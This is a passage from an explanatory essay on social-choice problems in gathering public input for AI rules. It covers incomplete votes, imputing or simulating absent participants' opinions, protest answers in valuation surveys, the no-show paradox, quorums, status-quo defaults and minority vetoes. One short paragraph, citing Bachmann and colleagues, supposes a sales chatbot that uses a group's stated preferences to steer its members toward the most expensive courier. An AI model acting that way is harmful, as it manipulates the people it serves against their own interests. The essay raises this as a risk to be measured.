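A platform can also reduce the need for guesses by choosing more carefully which statements to show. In *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022) treat the choice of statements as the election of a committee. Their basic standard of fairness is justified representation. If 1,000 people take part and the organisers select 10 statements, then among any 100 people who all agree with the same statement, at least one must agree with a selected statement.

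Incomplete votes make this hard to guarantee. Suppose half the participants agree only with statement 1, and the other half agree with both 2 and 3. Each statement has 50% support. If nobody votes on more than one of the three, the organisers can't tell that the supporters of 2 and 3 are the same people. If they choose two statements at random, they will choose 2 and 3 a third of the time, and half the participants will agree with neither.

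Halpern and colleagues prove that a platform can't realistically avoid this problem in general if it decides in advance which statements to show. The number of participants it needs can grow with the eleventh power of the number of statements, so doubling the statements could require about 2,000 times as many people. If the platform adapts by showing each newcomer the statements that look promising so far, doubling the statements requires only slightly more than twice as many people. In tests on real data from Polis and Reddit, an adaptive method chose representative statements even though each person voted on only a few.

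The guarantee holds only if each person votes on all the statements currently selected plus at least one other. That is easy if the organisers want five statements, but Anthropic's team was looking for 95 distinct ideas and the average participant cast 38 votes. The proof also assumes that the platform draws voters at random from the population it is meant to represent. If people choose whether to take part, the guarantee covers only the kinds of people who do.

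### How well the predictions hold up

Researchers usually test these predictions by hiding some real votes and counting how many the method gets right. That can be misleading. Suppose 95 people agree with a statement and five disagree. A method that predicts "agree" for everyone is right 95% of the time, but it misses all five people who disagree.

Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, tested whether predicted votes preserve the overall pattern of opinion. They used 14 consultations, including four new datasets with about 90,000 participants in total. They measured accuracy separately for agree and disagree votes and averaged the two, so the method that predicts "agree" for everyone would score only 50%. They also checked three other things:

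- whether each statement's level of support, once the method had filled in the blanks, stayed within the range that the real votes made plausible
- how far the predictions changed the support for a statement within the worst-affected group, such as one political camp
- whether people who had voted alike still ended up in the same groups

Accuracy was a poor guide to performance on the other checks. The most accurate method came fifth on the first and third checks and sixth on the second. No method kept support within the plausible range for more than 95% of statements in any consultation. For the worst-affected group, even the best method was off by an average of 21.7 points. On the third check, where a score of 100 means identical groups, the highest average score was 22.9.

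An error of 21.7 points could easily make a divisive rule look popular. Part of the error may come from thin data. Lequeu and colleagues could compare demographic groups in only three of the consultations, and in two of those each statement had about six votes on average. With so few votes, one wrong prediction can greatly change a group's estimated support. More votes per person reduced this error but did little to make the support levels more plausible or the groups more stable.

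Lequeu and colleagues discarded neutral votes to make the platforms comparable, and their completed tables contain only "agree" and "disagree". Someone who read a statement and chose not to take a side is therefore shown as agreeing or disagreeing. A developer that fills in missing votes should leave passes alone, because they record a person's choice.

### Simulating people who never took part

A language model can make the same kind of prediction. Lequeu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the statements a participant had supported and opposed, and asked whether that person would approve of another. They ran it only on the three consultations with demographic data, since the largest consultation would have needed 250 million predictions. Like the other methods, this one failed to keep enough statements within the plausible range.

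Equal accuracy for every group wouldn't protect minorities either. Lequeu and colleagues describe two groups with opposite opinions on two statements. If a model predicts 50% support for both statements in both groups, it is equally wrong about everyone, so a standard fairness test finds no problem, even though the predictions no longer show that the groups disagree. The same could happen to a religious minority that wants a chatbot to handle its scriptures differently from other books.

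Qwen3-8B could at least use each participant's own votes. A person who refused the whole consultation has cast none, so the model would have to rely on whatever else the developer knows, such as age, job and region. A simulation of the nurse from Ohio who objected to the company would probably give her the opinions of nurses who stayed. Weighting has the same weakness, but a fluent answer in the nurse's name may look more convincing than a weight of 2.5. The developer also can't check the simulation by hiding some of her votes and having the model predict them, because she didn't cast any.

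If a developer counted even an accurate simulation of people who refuse, those people would have no way to stay out. They are often rejecting the use of their data or their presence, as some residents of the Paris banlieues did. Lequeu and colleagues warn that their work doesn't justify replacing real participation with predicted preferences, which can only complement a consultation that is already broad and representative. They also raise a problem of accountability, since nobody expressed the opinions that a model supplies.

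One argument for simulating absent people's votes is that a developer who reports the participants' average as the public's view is also guessing about those people. A simulation might be a better guess, and a night-shift worker who wanted to take part but couldn't might be glad of it. This argument is much weaker for someone who refused, because that person has already given the developer an answer.

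Simulations are easier to defend as a way of deciding whom to ask next. Suppose 700 people answer and 300 don't, and a rule has majority support among the 700 but loses it once a model's predictions for the other 300 are added. The developer then has a reason to go back to those 300 with a shorter survey, a translator or an independent interviewer, but it should still report 700 participants.

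## How should protest answers inside a survey be counted?

Some participants use their answer to reject the question rather than passing or dropping out. One example is the parent who wrote across the school's form that the school should hire teachers first. Environmental and health economists have argued for decades about how to count these protest responses, because they often ask people to put a price on things that nobody sells.

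### A zero and the reason for it

Contingent valuation is a survey method that asks people the most they would pay for something without a market price, such as cleaner air or a better ambulance service. Economists average the answers and compare the result with what the thing would cost. Some people answer zero because the thing is worth nothing to them, which is called a true zero. Others value it but answer zero because they object to some part of the exercise, which is called a protest zero. Researchers ask a follow-up question to tell the two apart.

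Halstead, Luloff and Stevens (1992), in *Protest Bidders in Contingent Valuation*, give the full wording of a survey question about paying to protect wildlife. In spring 1989, they wrote to 1,500 randomly chosen households in New England about bald eagles, coyotes and wild turkeys. The eagle version asked people to imagine that budget cuts had ended public conservation programmes, and that the bird would disappear from the region unless a private trust fund paid to protect it. It then asked whether they would give the fund a specified sum, from $5 to $150, every year for five years. Anyone who said no had to choose a reason.

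| Reason | How the researchers counted it |
|---|---|
| The amount is too much, but I would give a smaller sum | A lower bid |
| The eagle should be preserved, but with money from taxes and licence fees | Protest against the method of payment |
| The eagle is not worth anything to me | True zero |
| Preserving the eagle matters to me, but I refuse to put a dollar value on it | Protest on ethical grounds |
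| Other (please explain) | Not a protest |

Across all the animals, 207 of 305 people bid zero, and 98 of those zeros were protests. About 62 people objected to the method of payment and 36 refused to name a price. Only one zero bidder in ten said the animal was worth nothing, while 42% chose "other", so the number of protests could have been much higher if the researchers had sorted those explanations too. Halstead and colleagues also warn that a ready-made list can influence people's answers, and that some may have picked the reason that sounded best.

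### Which reasons count as protest

Rankin and Robinson (2018), in *Accounting for Protest Zeros in Contingent Valuation Studies*, reviewed 38 valuation studies and found agreement that a zero from someone who can't afford to pay is a true zero, because economists measure value by what people would actually give up. They also found agreement that zeros from people who distrust the government or object to the tax are protest zeros, because those answers reveal little about what the thing is worth to them.

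Researchers disagree about much of the rest. In a study of adding folic acid to flour, researchers counted a zero from someone who was "against universal additives in principle" as a true zero. They also counted zeros from people who distrusted the programme as true, whereas an agricultural study classed people who doubted that its proposal would succeed as protesters. When people gave zeros because they found it hard to put a price on pain or on their child's safety, one study treated the zeros as true and others treated them as protest. One study even classed "I can't afford this" as protest. Rankin and Robinson add that many researchers state their rule vaguely or not at all.

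Meyerhoff and Liebe (2010), in *Determinants of protest responses in environmental valuation*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They compared 254 samples from 157 studies, most of which didn't adequately report how researchers had identified and handled protest responses. A reader of such a study can't tell whether an average of $40 describes everyone who answered or only those who accepted the question.

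### How common protest is, and who protests

*A Meta-study Investigating the Sources of Protest Behaviour in Stated Preference Surveys* (Meyerhoff, Mørkbak and Olsen, 2013) uses the full data from 38 surveys with 52,935 respondents. About 11% were protesters. They made up more than two in five of the people unwilling to pay, so a researcher who took every refusal at face value would often have been wrong. The protest rate ranged from two of 6,422 respondents in one survey to 56% of 1,387 in another.

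The estimated odds of protesting (the chance that someone protests divided by the chance that they don't) rose by about 1% with each year of age, which makes them about 35% higher for a 65-year-old than for a 35-year-old. They were 15% higher for people with children at home and 24% lower for people who used the thing in question. Gender and income made no clear difference.

The design of the survey often mattered more. In surveys that asked people to choose between priced options, the odds of protest were more than five times higher for things without a market, such as a landscape, than for ordinary goods. The odds were 68% higher when people had to think of a sum themselves than when they chose between priced options. Surveys with longer descriptions had less protest, which suggests that some people protest because they don't know enough to answer. The odds in online surveys were less than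 half those in other surveys, although Rankin and Robinson cite a study in which 4% protested on the web and nobody did in person.

Payment by tax had no clear effect on protest in the 38 surveys, even though people often say they object to the tax. This may be because people protest against whichever method of payment they are offered. In the eagle survey, the largest group of protesters objected to a donation and wanted a tax instead.

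Differences between the surveys accounted for 58% of the variation in protest. Some of this must come from how the surveys identified protesters, because Meyerhoff and colleagues kept each survey's own definition. Even so, a developer shouldn't assume that a fixed share of the public will protest in any survey.

### One set of answers, three averages

Suppose researchers ask 100 people what they would pay to protect a wetland. Sixty name a sum, averaging $50. Fifteen give true zeros, and 25 protest.

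| Treatment of the 25 protesters | Calculation | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as zero | $3,000 ÷ 100 | $30 |
| Drop them | $3,000 ÷ 75 | $40 |
| Assume they resemble the 60 bidders | $4,250 ÷ 100 | $42.50 |

If protection costs $35 a person, the wetland fails the test in the first row and passes it in the other two, even though the survey answers are the same in all three.

Dropping protesters is the most common treatment. The economist A. M. Freeman defended it in 1986, arguing that someone who bids zero because they already have a right to the wetland hasn't revealed what it is worth to them. But the $40 average describes all 100 people only if the protesters would also have paid $40 on average. Halstead and colleagues point out that people may throw a survey away because the subject bores them, while protesters may care about it intensely. An official American panel that included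 the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow worried that removing people could leave a sample of "interested and specially instructed quasi-experts".

The argument for counting protests as zero is that people are judging a whole policy, including who pays and how. If the government would fund the wetland through a tax, someone who rejects the tax opposes the policy. This argument is persuasive when the survey describes an actual proposal, but much weaker when the tax is only a way to measure how much people value the wetland, because many protesters value it highly.

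Giving protesters an average bid keeps them in the sample and avoids treating an objection as indifference. Researchers can use the average for people with similar traits instead of the average for everyone. Either way, they assume people who rejected the question would have answered it like those who accepted it, which shared traits don't guarantee. Halstead and colleagues tried to distinguish protesters from other respondents by age, income, education, outdoor activities and attitudes to wildlife, but could not do so effectively. The protesters may have been typical, or they may have differed in something the survey didn't measure, such as whether they thought it wrong to put a price on an eagle.

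Statistical models that correct for selection offer a fourth treatment. The Heckman selection model first predicts each person's chance of protesting from traits such as age. It then predicts the bids of the people who didn't protest, with an extra term:

$$E(\text{bid}_i \mid \text{no protest}) = x_i\beta + c\,\lambda_i$$

Here $x_i\beta$ is the value that a person's traits predict, whether or not that person protests. The term $\lambda_i$ is larger for people whose traits make protest more likely, and $c$ shows whether the unmeasured reasons for protesting are related to value. If $c$ is positive, people who answered despite being likely to protest bid more than their traits predict, so the protesters probably value the wetland less than their traits predict. Berinsky used the same reasoning to estimate the hidden opinions of people who said "don't know" about school integration.

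The model works best if the researcher has data on something that affects whether people protest but not how much they value the wetland, such as randomly assigned question wording. Without such data, the correction depends heavily on assumptions about the unmeasured factors.

Researchers have several rival models for handling protest answers. Multiple imputation replaces each protest with a range of plausible bids, based on the other answers, and combines the results. Rankin and Robinson cite a study in which it was less biased than the Heckman model, and a health economics review that preferred a double-hurdle model, which analyses the decision to protest separately from the bid. No real survey records what its protesters would have bid, so researchers can't check directly which model is right. Rankin and Robinson suggest a simpler approach, which is to compare protesters with the people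 who named a sum and, if the two groups differ, publish the results both with and without the protesters.

None of these treatments deals with people who object but answer anyway. Meyerhoff and colleagues describe earlier work that found that some people who are willing to pay hold the same protest beliefs as those who refuse. A person who thinks the government should pay might still write down $10, and that answer would stay in the average.

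Removing protesters can also make the public look keener on change. In a choice experiment, people choose between several options with different features and prices, one of which is normally to leave things as they are. *Choosing not to choose* (Barreiro-Hurle, Espinosa-Goded and colleagues, 2018) analysed environmental studies of this kind. People often had a stronger preference for no change than the options' features could explain, and this preference was weaker when researchers had excluded protest responses.

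### Protest in a survey about AI

Nobody designed these methods for chatbot rules, so applying them to AI surveys is an inference. Suppose a company asks 100 people whether a companion chatbot for children should remind its users every hour that it isn't human. Sixty agree, 15 disagree and 25 write "do not build this". Support is 60% if the company counts the protests as disagreement and 80% if it drops them. But the protesters would quite likely want the reminder if the chatbot were going to exist anyway, and counting them as agreeing raises support to 85%. If the rule were instead that the chatbot should tell children it loves them, and the answers split the same way, most of the protesters would probably be against the rule, and 60% would be the better figure. The company therefore can't count protests the same way for every rule. It should also publish the number of protests separately,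 because none of these percentages shows that a quarter of the participants opposed the product.

Organisers may exclude a protest before anyone has to decide how to count it. According to *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023), organisers who use Polis typically keep statements on-topic. If the topic is which rules a chatbot should follow, "do not build this" is off-topic.

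In its 2023 instructions, Anthropic treated the product as already decided, telling participants that the AI "will be widely used" and asking for help in picking its rules. None of the deleted statements that Huang and colleagues quote is an outright protest. The closest is a proposal to keep AI from people with a criminal record and to set it up to limit illegal uses. It doesn't reject the chatbot, but part of it is about who may have the product, and no rule about the chatbot's answers could settle that.

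The moderators kept some critical statements, though. Participants voted on "AI should not give advice", which rejects one of the main uses of a chatbot, and on a statement that developers should not train AI on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. Both failed because too few people agreed. Losing a vote is better for an objector than deletion, because the vote records how many people shared the view. Anthropic published the data from before and after processing, so a researcher could count the protests among the deleted statements. The website also had a form for further comments, but Huang and colleagues report that nobody used it to describe a negative experience.

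The cleaning of OpenAI's CoVal dataset carries a similar risk. Hitzig and colleagues used language models to remove participants' criteria that were unclear, contradictory or irrelevant, as well as those that didn't follow the instructions, such as "Yes", "+1" and "I like this". This step would probably have kept "the model should refuse to discuss this", since that describes an answer, but removed "a company shouldn't be deciding this".

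For three of the prompts, Hitzig and colleagues print all 35 criteria in the full version, and none of them rejects the exercise. This is weak evidence that nobody protested, because the criteria had already been cleaned. The researchers acknowledge that the language models' quirks may have affected the cleaning, and say that human review and the release of the full version reduce the problem. But the full version leaves out whatever the first round of cleaning deleted. If a protest survived, only its author could have rated it, because participants didn't see one another's criteria. It would probably also have conflicted with the other criteria for the prompt, which would have kept it out of the core version.

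### Where the comparison fails

Most of the protesters in the eagle survey objected to how they would have to pay, but a survey about chatbot rules involves no payment. The 11% average from the valuation surveys is therefore no guide to how many people would protest against an AI survey.

Economists can count someone who can't afford to protect a wetland as a true zero, because ability to pay is part of what they are measuring. A developer can't do the same with someone who can't read the language of an AI survey, because that person has a view about chatbots that the survey failed to collect.

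By definition, a protest zero comes from a person who values the thing at more than zero, so economists look for a higher figure behind it. The most important difference is that a person who writes "do not build this" may mean exactly that. The closest case in the valuation studies is the person who opposed additives in principle, whose answer the researchers kept as a real opinion. A developer following their example would count opposition to the product as a survey result.

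Finally, economists can look for protesters among the people who offer to pay nothing or always choose to leave things as they are. AI surveys often have no equivalent option. Someone who ranks four chatbot answers produces an order even if they find all four unacceptable. A developer could add "none of these" and ask people who choose it whether they want a different answer, think the chatbot should not discuss the subject, or object to the company or the product.

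The wording of that option would need testing. Meyerhoff and colleagues cite an experiment in which three times as many people protested when the option was to keep their current situation as when it was "none of these". In their own 38 surveys, however, offering the current situation was associated with less protest.

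## How do voting rules treat people who abstain or stay home?

An aggregation rule has to handle both the protest answers that survive data cleaning and the gaps left by passes and refusals. Under some rules, people who stay home simply lose influence. Under others, people can get a result they like better by staying home than by voting sincerely, and opponents can defeat a proposal by staying away when voting against it would have failed.

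### How voting can backfire

In an instant runoff, voters rank the options. If no option is the first choice of more than half the voters, the rule eliminates the one with the fewest first choices and moves those ballots to their next choice. It repeats this until one option has a majority.

Suppose 33 people rank three things a chatbot could do when a pupil asks for a homework essay. It could refuse (A), coach the pupil through writing it (B), or write it (C).

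| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | A (refuse) | B (coach) | C (write it) |
| 10 | B (coach) | C (write it) | A (refuse) |
| 12 | C (write it) | B (coach) | A (refuse) |

B has the fewest first choices, so it is eliminated. Its ten ballots move to C, which beats A by 22 to 11. If two of the people who rank A first stay home, A has only nine first choices and is eliminated instead. Its ballots move to B, which beats C by 19 to 12. By staying home, the two absent voters, who wanted the chatbot to refuse, get their second choice instead of their last.

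Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams first described this problem and called it the no-show paradox. To exploit it, the two voters would need to know roughly how everyone else would vote, which participants in an online survey rarely do. But a group that boycotts for other reasons could trigger it by accident.

The participation axiom rules the paradox out. It requires that nobody gets a worse outcome by voting sincerely than by staying home. If $R$ is the full set of ballots, $R-i$ is the same set without voter $i$'s ballot, and $f$ is the voting rule, then the axiom says

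$$f(R) \succeq_i f(R-i)$$

for every voter and every possible set of ballots. The symbol $\succeq_i$ means that voter $i$ likes the first result at least as much as the second.

### Which rules satisfy the axiom

Scoring rules satisfy it, as long as they break ties in a fixed order. These rules give each option points for its place on each ballot and add the points up. Plurality gives one point to a voter's first choice and nothing to the rest. With three options, the Borda rule gives two points to a voter's first choice, one to the second and none to the third.

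Suppose A would win without Maria's ballot. Her ballot gives A at least as many points as it gives any option she likes less, so none of those can overtake A. Her vote can therefore only change the winner to an option she prefers. The same argument covers approval voting, in which people tick every option they find acceptable, as long as nobody ticks an option while leaving blank one they like more.

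In the homework example, B wins under Borda with 43 points to C's 34 and A's 22, and it still wins if the two voters stay home. Plurality chooses C both times, so nobody has a reason to regret voting. But C is an odd winner, since 21 of the 33 voters prefer B to C and 22 prefer B to A. B is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other one in head-to-head majority votes, and many theorists think a rule should always choose such an option if there is one. Plurality and instant runoff don't choose B here, and Borda can fail to choose the Condorcet winner with other ballots.

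Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with at least four options and 25 voters, no rule can always choose the Condorcet winner and also satisfy participation. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, found that the impossibility begins at exactly 12 voters. They wrote both requirements as a logical formula and had a computer search for a voting rule that satisfied it. For four options and up to 11 voters, the computer found one, a table with 1,204,215 entries. For 12 voters it found that no such rule exists, and the researchers extracted a proof that a person can check by hand.

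The proof starts with ten voters. Two rank the options in the order ABDC, two DCAB, three BDCA and three CABD. No option beats all the others, so a rule that meets both requirements could choose any of the four. Assume it chooses A or B. (If it chooses C or D, the same argument works after swapping A with D and B with C.)

1. Two voters who rank the options ABCD join. They can't end up worse off, so the winner is still A or B.
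2. Suppose it is A. Two BDCA voters leave. A was their last choice, and leaving can't get them anything better, so A still wins. An ACDB voter then joins and can't lose a first choice by doing so, so A wins again. But C now beats each of the other options by 6 to 5, and the rule should have chosen C.
3. The winner after step 1 must therefore be B. Both DCAB voters leave, and B still wins because it was their last choice. Two CABD voters leave, after which the winner can only be B or D.
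4. If it is B, a BADC voter joins and B must still win, but A now beats every other option. If it is D, one ABCD voter leaves and three DCBA voters join. D must still win, but B now beats every other option.

Every path ends in a contradiction, so no rule can meet both requirements.

Some rules can violate participation with fewer voters. Maximin, which chooses the option whose worst head-to-head result is the least bad, can do so with four options once there are seven voters. Moulin showed that with three options it never does if it breaks ties in a fixed order. The Kemeny rule, which chooses the ranking that agrees best with the voters' own rankings, can violate participation with four voters and four options.

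These results prove that failures can happen, but not how often. A committee of 11 people choosing between four draft rules could avoid the problem by using the computer's table. A consultation with 1,000 participants has to give up one of the two requirements. If the organisers have promised people that taking part can't hurt them, they should use a scoring rule and accept that it will sometimes reject an option that would beat each of the others head-to-head.

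### Can answering an AI developer make things worse?

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, apply the participation axiom to AI by treating a finished system as a voting rule. The system receives a user's request and the stated preferences of the people and groups it affects, and produces an answer. Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on degree courses. Education authorities want it to cover public and private institutions, parents' associations want it to mention scholarships, and each university wants it to feature its own courses. Under the axiom, a parents' association that states its preference must not get an answer it likes less than the one it would have got by saying nothing.

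Bachmann and colleagues warn that this is far from guaranteed, because a system may use what people reveal to pursue its own main objective. For example, if a sales chatbot learns that a group cares most about fast delivery, it could steer the group's members toward the most expensive courier.

They suggest measuring how often a system violates the axiom. A tester would run the system on many requests with everyone's preferences included, run it again with one stakeholder left out, and count how often that stakeholder does at least as well when included. They have not tried this on any model. The score would depend heavily on the choice of requests, and the tester would have to repeat each run because a chatbot can answer the same request differently each time. Leaving a stakeholder out is easy if the preferences are part of the chatbot's instructions, but if they are part of its training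 data, every omission requires training another model. A system that ignored everyone would get a perfect score, so the tester would need a second measure of whether people's input changes anything.

Halpern and colleagues describe an ideal case for models that learn from people's choices between two answers. In this case, the developer knows what share of people prefer each answer in every pair, and can give every answer its own score. The usual training method then ranks the answers exactly as the Borda rule would. If every rater compares every pair, the top answer therefore satisfies participation, as it does under any scoring rule.

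But many developers reduce the judgements on each pair to a majority verdict before training. Halpern and colleagues point out that training then ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. This rule always puts a Condorcet winner first, because a Condorcet winner wins all its contests. By the theorem above, the guarantee therefore fails once there are at least four answers and 12 raters, and a rater can get a worse result by taking part.

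Real models also have to score answers that nobody has compared, so a person's rating can backfire in another way. Suppose a simple scorer looks only at length, and earlier ratings have given it a slight preference for long answers. A nurse compares two answers about a drug and picks the shorter one because the longer one gives the wrong dose. Her choice makes the scorer favor short answers on every subject, including many where she wanted detail. Real scorers use far more than length, but they also have to extrapolate from a person's choice to other questions.

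Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, observed a related problem when they trained six versions of Llama, Meta's family of open models, with Direct Preference Optimization. This method trains a model on people's choices without building a separate scorer. The researchers compared the scores of the preferred and rejected answers before and after each training update, and found that the preferred answer's score sometimes fell.

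They also prove that, under mild assumptions, adding a comparison with a very small weight can't shrink the gap between the preferred answer and the rejected one. But the rater can still end up with a worse result if a third answer overtakes the preferred one. Suppose the answers X, Y and Z score 2.0, 1.0 and 1.9, and a rater who likes Z least reports preferring X to Y. If X falls to 1.8 and Y to 0.5 while Z stays at 1.9, the gap between X and Y has grown, but Z now has the highest score, so the rater would have done better not to report the comparison.

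In *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models*, Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025) report that the only earlier methods proven to raise a preferred answer's score can't score answers that haven't been compared. They present a new class of models that can do both under certain conditions, but their experiments show that the guarantee is far from general. The guarantee is also narrower than participation, which concerns everything a rater cares about. Nobody seems to have tested participation on a large language model.

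Random dictatorship satisfies the axiom. It picks a participant at random and does what that person wants. Someone who stays home has no chance of being picked. Taking part with 99 others would give that person a 1% chance and leave the others' relative chances unchanged, so joining can't make the lottery worse for that person. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a simplified mathematical setting, a single model can give everyone the same average benefit as this lottery, or very nearly the same. It also shows that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences.

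### Yes, no, abstain and absent

When people vote on a single proposal, how a rule treats abstentions can matter as much as how it treats votes. Older mathematical models of voting allowed only yes and no. In the 1990s, Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover added abstention as a third choice, because real rules often give it an effect of its own. In the United Nations Security Council, a resolution on a substantive matter needs nine yes votes out of 15, and a "no" from any of the five permanent members blocks it. An abstention by a permanent member neither counts toward the nine nor blocks the resolution, so a model with only yes and no can't describe it.

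Annick Laruelle and Federico Valenciano later separated abstaining from staying home, so each voter has four options: voting yes, voting no, abstaining or staying home. In their framework, a voting rule specifies the result for every possible division of voters among these options. The table shows what an opponent of a proposal achieves with each option other than voting yes.

| The proposal passes if | Voting no | Attending and abstaining | Staying home |
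|---|---|---|---|
| More people vote yes than no | Counts against it | No effect | No effect |
| More than half of those present vote yes | Counts against it | Counts against it | No effect |
| More than half of all eligible people vote yes | Counts against it | Counts against it | Counts against it |
| More people vote yes than no, and at least half of those eligible attend | Counts against it, but helps reach the required turnout | Helps reach the required turnout | Can defeat it by keeping turnout too low |

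Polis's consensus score resembles the second rule, since a pass lowers it as much as a disagreement does and a person who never opened the page has no effect. To use the third or fourth rule, a developer has to know how many people were eligible, which an open call for comments can't establish.

### How a quorum rewards staying home

A quorum is a minimum turnout, or a minimum share of all eligible people, that a result needs to count. Organisers use it to stop a handful of enthusiasts from deciding for everyone. Suppose 100 people are eligible and at least 50 must vote. If 40 vote yes and 15 vote no, turnout is 55 and the proposal passes. If six of the opponents stay home, turnout is 49 and the proposal fails, although support among those who voted has risen from 73% to 82%.

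This violates the participation axiom, because the six opponents get the result they want only by not voting. Each opponent who did vote helped the proposal by bringing it closer to the quorum. Once opponents understand this, they have a reason to organise a boycott, and turnout no longer measures how many people were interested in the question.

The effect of abstaining also depends on how a quorum is defined. *Measuring social consensus* (2024) distinguishes a quorum that counts everyone present from one that counts only people who don't abstain. If 40 people vote yes, five vote no and ten attend but abstain, the proposal meets a 50-person quorum under the first definition but not the second. Someone who clicks "pass" on every question may therefore help validate the result without having given an opinion. Participants can't judge whether passing is neutral unless the organisers tell them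 which definition applies.

Organisers can remove the incentive to stay home by requiring a minimum number of yes votes instead of a minimum turnout. Suppose the proposal needs at least 30 yes votes and more yes votes than no votes. The 40 supporters meet that minimum whether or not the opponents attend, so opponents can only help their side by voting no. The rule still prevents a very small group from passing a proposal.

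A quorum for an AI survey needs to be defined carefully. A survey company that must deliver 1,000 completed answers will keep inviting people until it has them, so it would always meet a quorum of 1,000 participants, however many people refused. A quorum based on the share of invited people who take part could be too hard to meet. About 3% of the people contacted for the three Belgian citizens' forums accepted, so a 50% turnout rule would have invalidated all of them.

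### Sixty-five per cent of whom?

Suppose 1,000 people are eligible to vote on a chatbot rule, 800 vote, and 520 approve. The rule then has the support of 65% of those who voted and at least 52% of those eligible, because some of the 200 people who didn't vote may also approve of it.

*Measuring social consensus* lists four groups that an organiser can use as the denominator. To continue the example, suppose 100 of the 800 voters chose "no opinion", and the original list had 1,040 names, 40 of them for closed accounts.

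| Denominator | Number of people | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Every place on the list | 1,040 | 50% |
| Places that somebody fills | 1,000 | 52% |
| People who took part | 800 | 65% |
| People who gave an opinion | 700 | 74.3% |

The rule has a two-thirds majority on the last line and no majority on the first, so an organiser who picks the denominator after seeing the votes can often pick the result. According to *Binary Voting with Delegable Proxy* (2017), voting rules in practice often require both that a large enough share of the population votes and that a large enough share of those votes is in favour. A developer could do the same, as long as it published both thresholds in advance and took account of the incentive to stay home.

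Removing participants after the vote also changes the denominator. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many answers in the human ratings used to train models don't express a real preference. They examined two datasets of this kind. When they removed the raters whose answers were most inconsistent, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Their argument is a good reason to check answers, but the inconsistency leaned in a particular direction, so the filter removed more than random noise. As with protest answers, a developer should publish the result both with and without the people it removed.

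### Protecting what already exists

One response to low turnout is to make change harder. Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Reality-Aware Social Choice*, argue that every vote should include the status quo as an option. People can keep the status quo by voting no on a single proposal, but a list of several proposals often omits that option, which in effect lets whoever wrote the list veto it.

Shapiro and Talmon give an example with nine voters, three proposals and the status quo. Four voters rank proposal C first, three prefer A and two prefer B, and all nine rank the status quo second. C wins under plurality with four votes, although the other five voters prefer the status quo to C. The ballots wouldn't record that preference if the status quo weren't an option. Shapiro and Talmon compare requiring this option to a suggestion by Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, that elections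 include a fictitious candidate for voters who oppose all the real ones. In a consultation on a new chatbot, the equivalent option would be not to release it.

Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, use the status quo to protect people who don't vote. Their model also allows for fake voters, or sybils, such as bots and people who register twice. Let $\sigma$ be the fake share of everyone on the voting list and $\mu$ the share who are genuine but absent. The remaining people are genuine and vote. The rule adds virtual votes for the status quo, equal to $\tau$ times the number of votes cast, and then applies an ordinary majority. Meir and colleagues want it to meet two conditions:

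- Safety means that a proposal can't pass unless most genuine people support it, including those who are absent.
- Liveness means that the genuine people who vote can change the status quo if they all want to, even if every fake voter opposes them.

Safety requires enough virtual votes, and liveness requires that there aren't too many:

$$\frac{1+\sigma}{1-\mu}-1 \;\le\; \tau \;<\; \frac{2(1-\sigma-\mu)}{1-\mu}-1$$

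Suppose a list of 100 names includes ten fakes and 20 genuine people who stay home. The other 80, including all the fakes, vote. The formula puts $\tau$ between 0.375 and 0.75. At 0.375, the rule adds 30 virtual votes, so a proposal needs at least 56 of the 80 real votes to win. If it gets exactly 56, including all ten fakes, it has 46 genuine supporters. Even if all 20 absent people are against it, only 44 genuine people oppose it. The rule is also live, because the 70 genuine voters could reach 56 votes on their own.

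Some value of $\tau$ meets both conditions only if

$$3\sigma + 2\mu < 1$$

With no fakes, the absent share must be less than half. That limit falls to just under 35% with 10% fakes and just under 20% with 20% fakes. Meir and colleagues prove that no other voting rule can do better if absent people might hold any opinion.

If the absent are a random selection of genuine people, so that their opinions match those of the genuine voters, the limit relaxes to $3\sigma + \mu < 1$, which means that fakes must cast less than a third of the votes. In the example above, ten virtual votes would then be enough, and a proposal would need 46 of the 80 votes instead of 56. A consultation could meet this condition even if 97% of people were absent, but it would have no chance of meeting the stricter one. The relaxed limit doesn't apply if some people stay away because they object to the developer, since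 their absence isn't random.

The model also protects absent people only against change. That makes sense when the status quo is tolerable or a bad change would be hard to reverse. In a consultation on an existing specification, however, the status quo is usually the developer's text. The virtual votes assigned to absent people would then count toward keeping the developer's rules, even though some of those people may have stayed away because they dislike the rules. A developer could reduce this problem by choosing a more neutral default, such as suspending a disputed feature until enough people have voted on it.

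### Giving minorities a veto

However many people vote, a majority can pass a rule that a minority finds intolerable. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy et al., 2026) studies voting rules that let a minority block such results. In its model of collective consent, each voter ranks the options and also says which ones are acceptable. The outcome is the set of options society consents to, which may include all of them or none. Someone else then chooses from that set. This suits a developer that wants to know which behaviours society would accept before it chooses one.

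They call their main rule for protecting minorities the Disapproval Veto Core. Let $n$ be the number of voters and $|S|$ the number in some group $S$. The group blocks an option if it meets two conditions:

- Every member finds the option unacceptable.
- The share of all options that every member prefers to it is greater than $1 - |S|/n$.

The second condition lets a group block options in proportion to its size, but only if its members agree on which options are worse than others. Suppose 20 of 100 voters belong to a religious minority, and they all rank the same one of ten chatbot behaviours last and find it unacceptable. To block it, they must all prefer more than 80% of the options to it. They prefer the other nine, which is 90%, so they block it even if the other 80 voters love it. They can't block their second-worst option, because they agree on only eight better ones, which is exactly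 80%.

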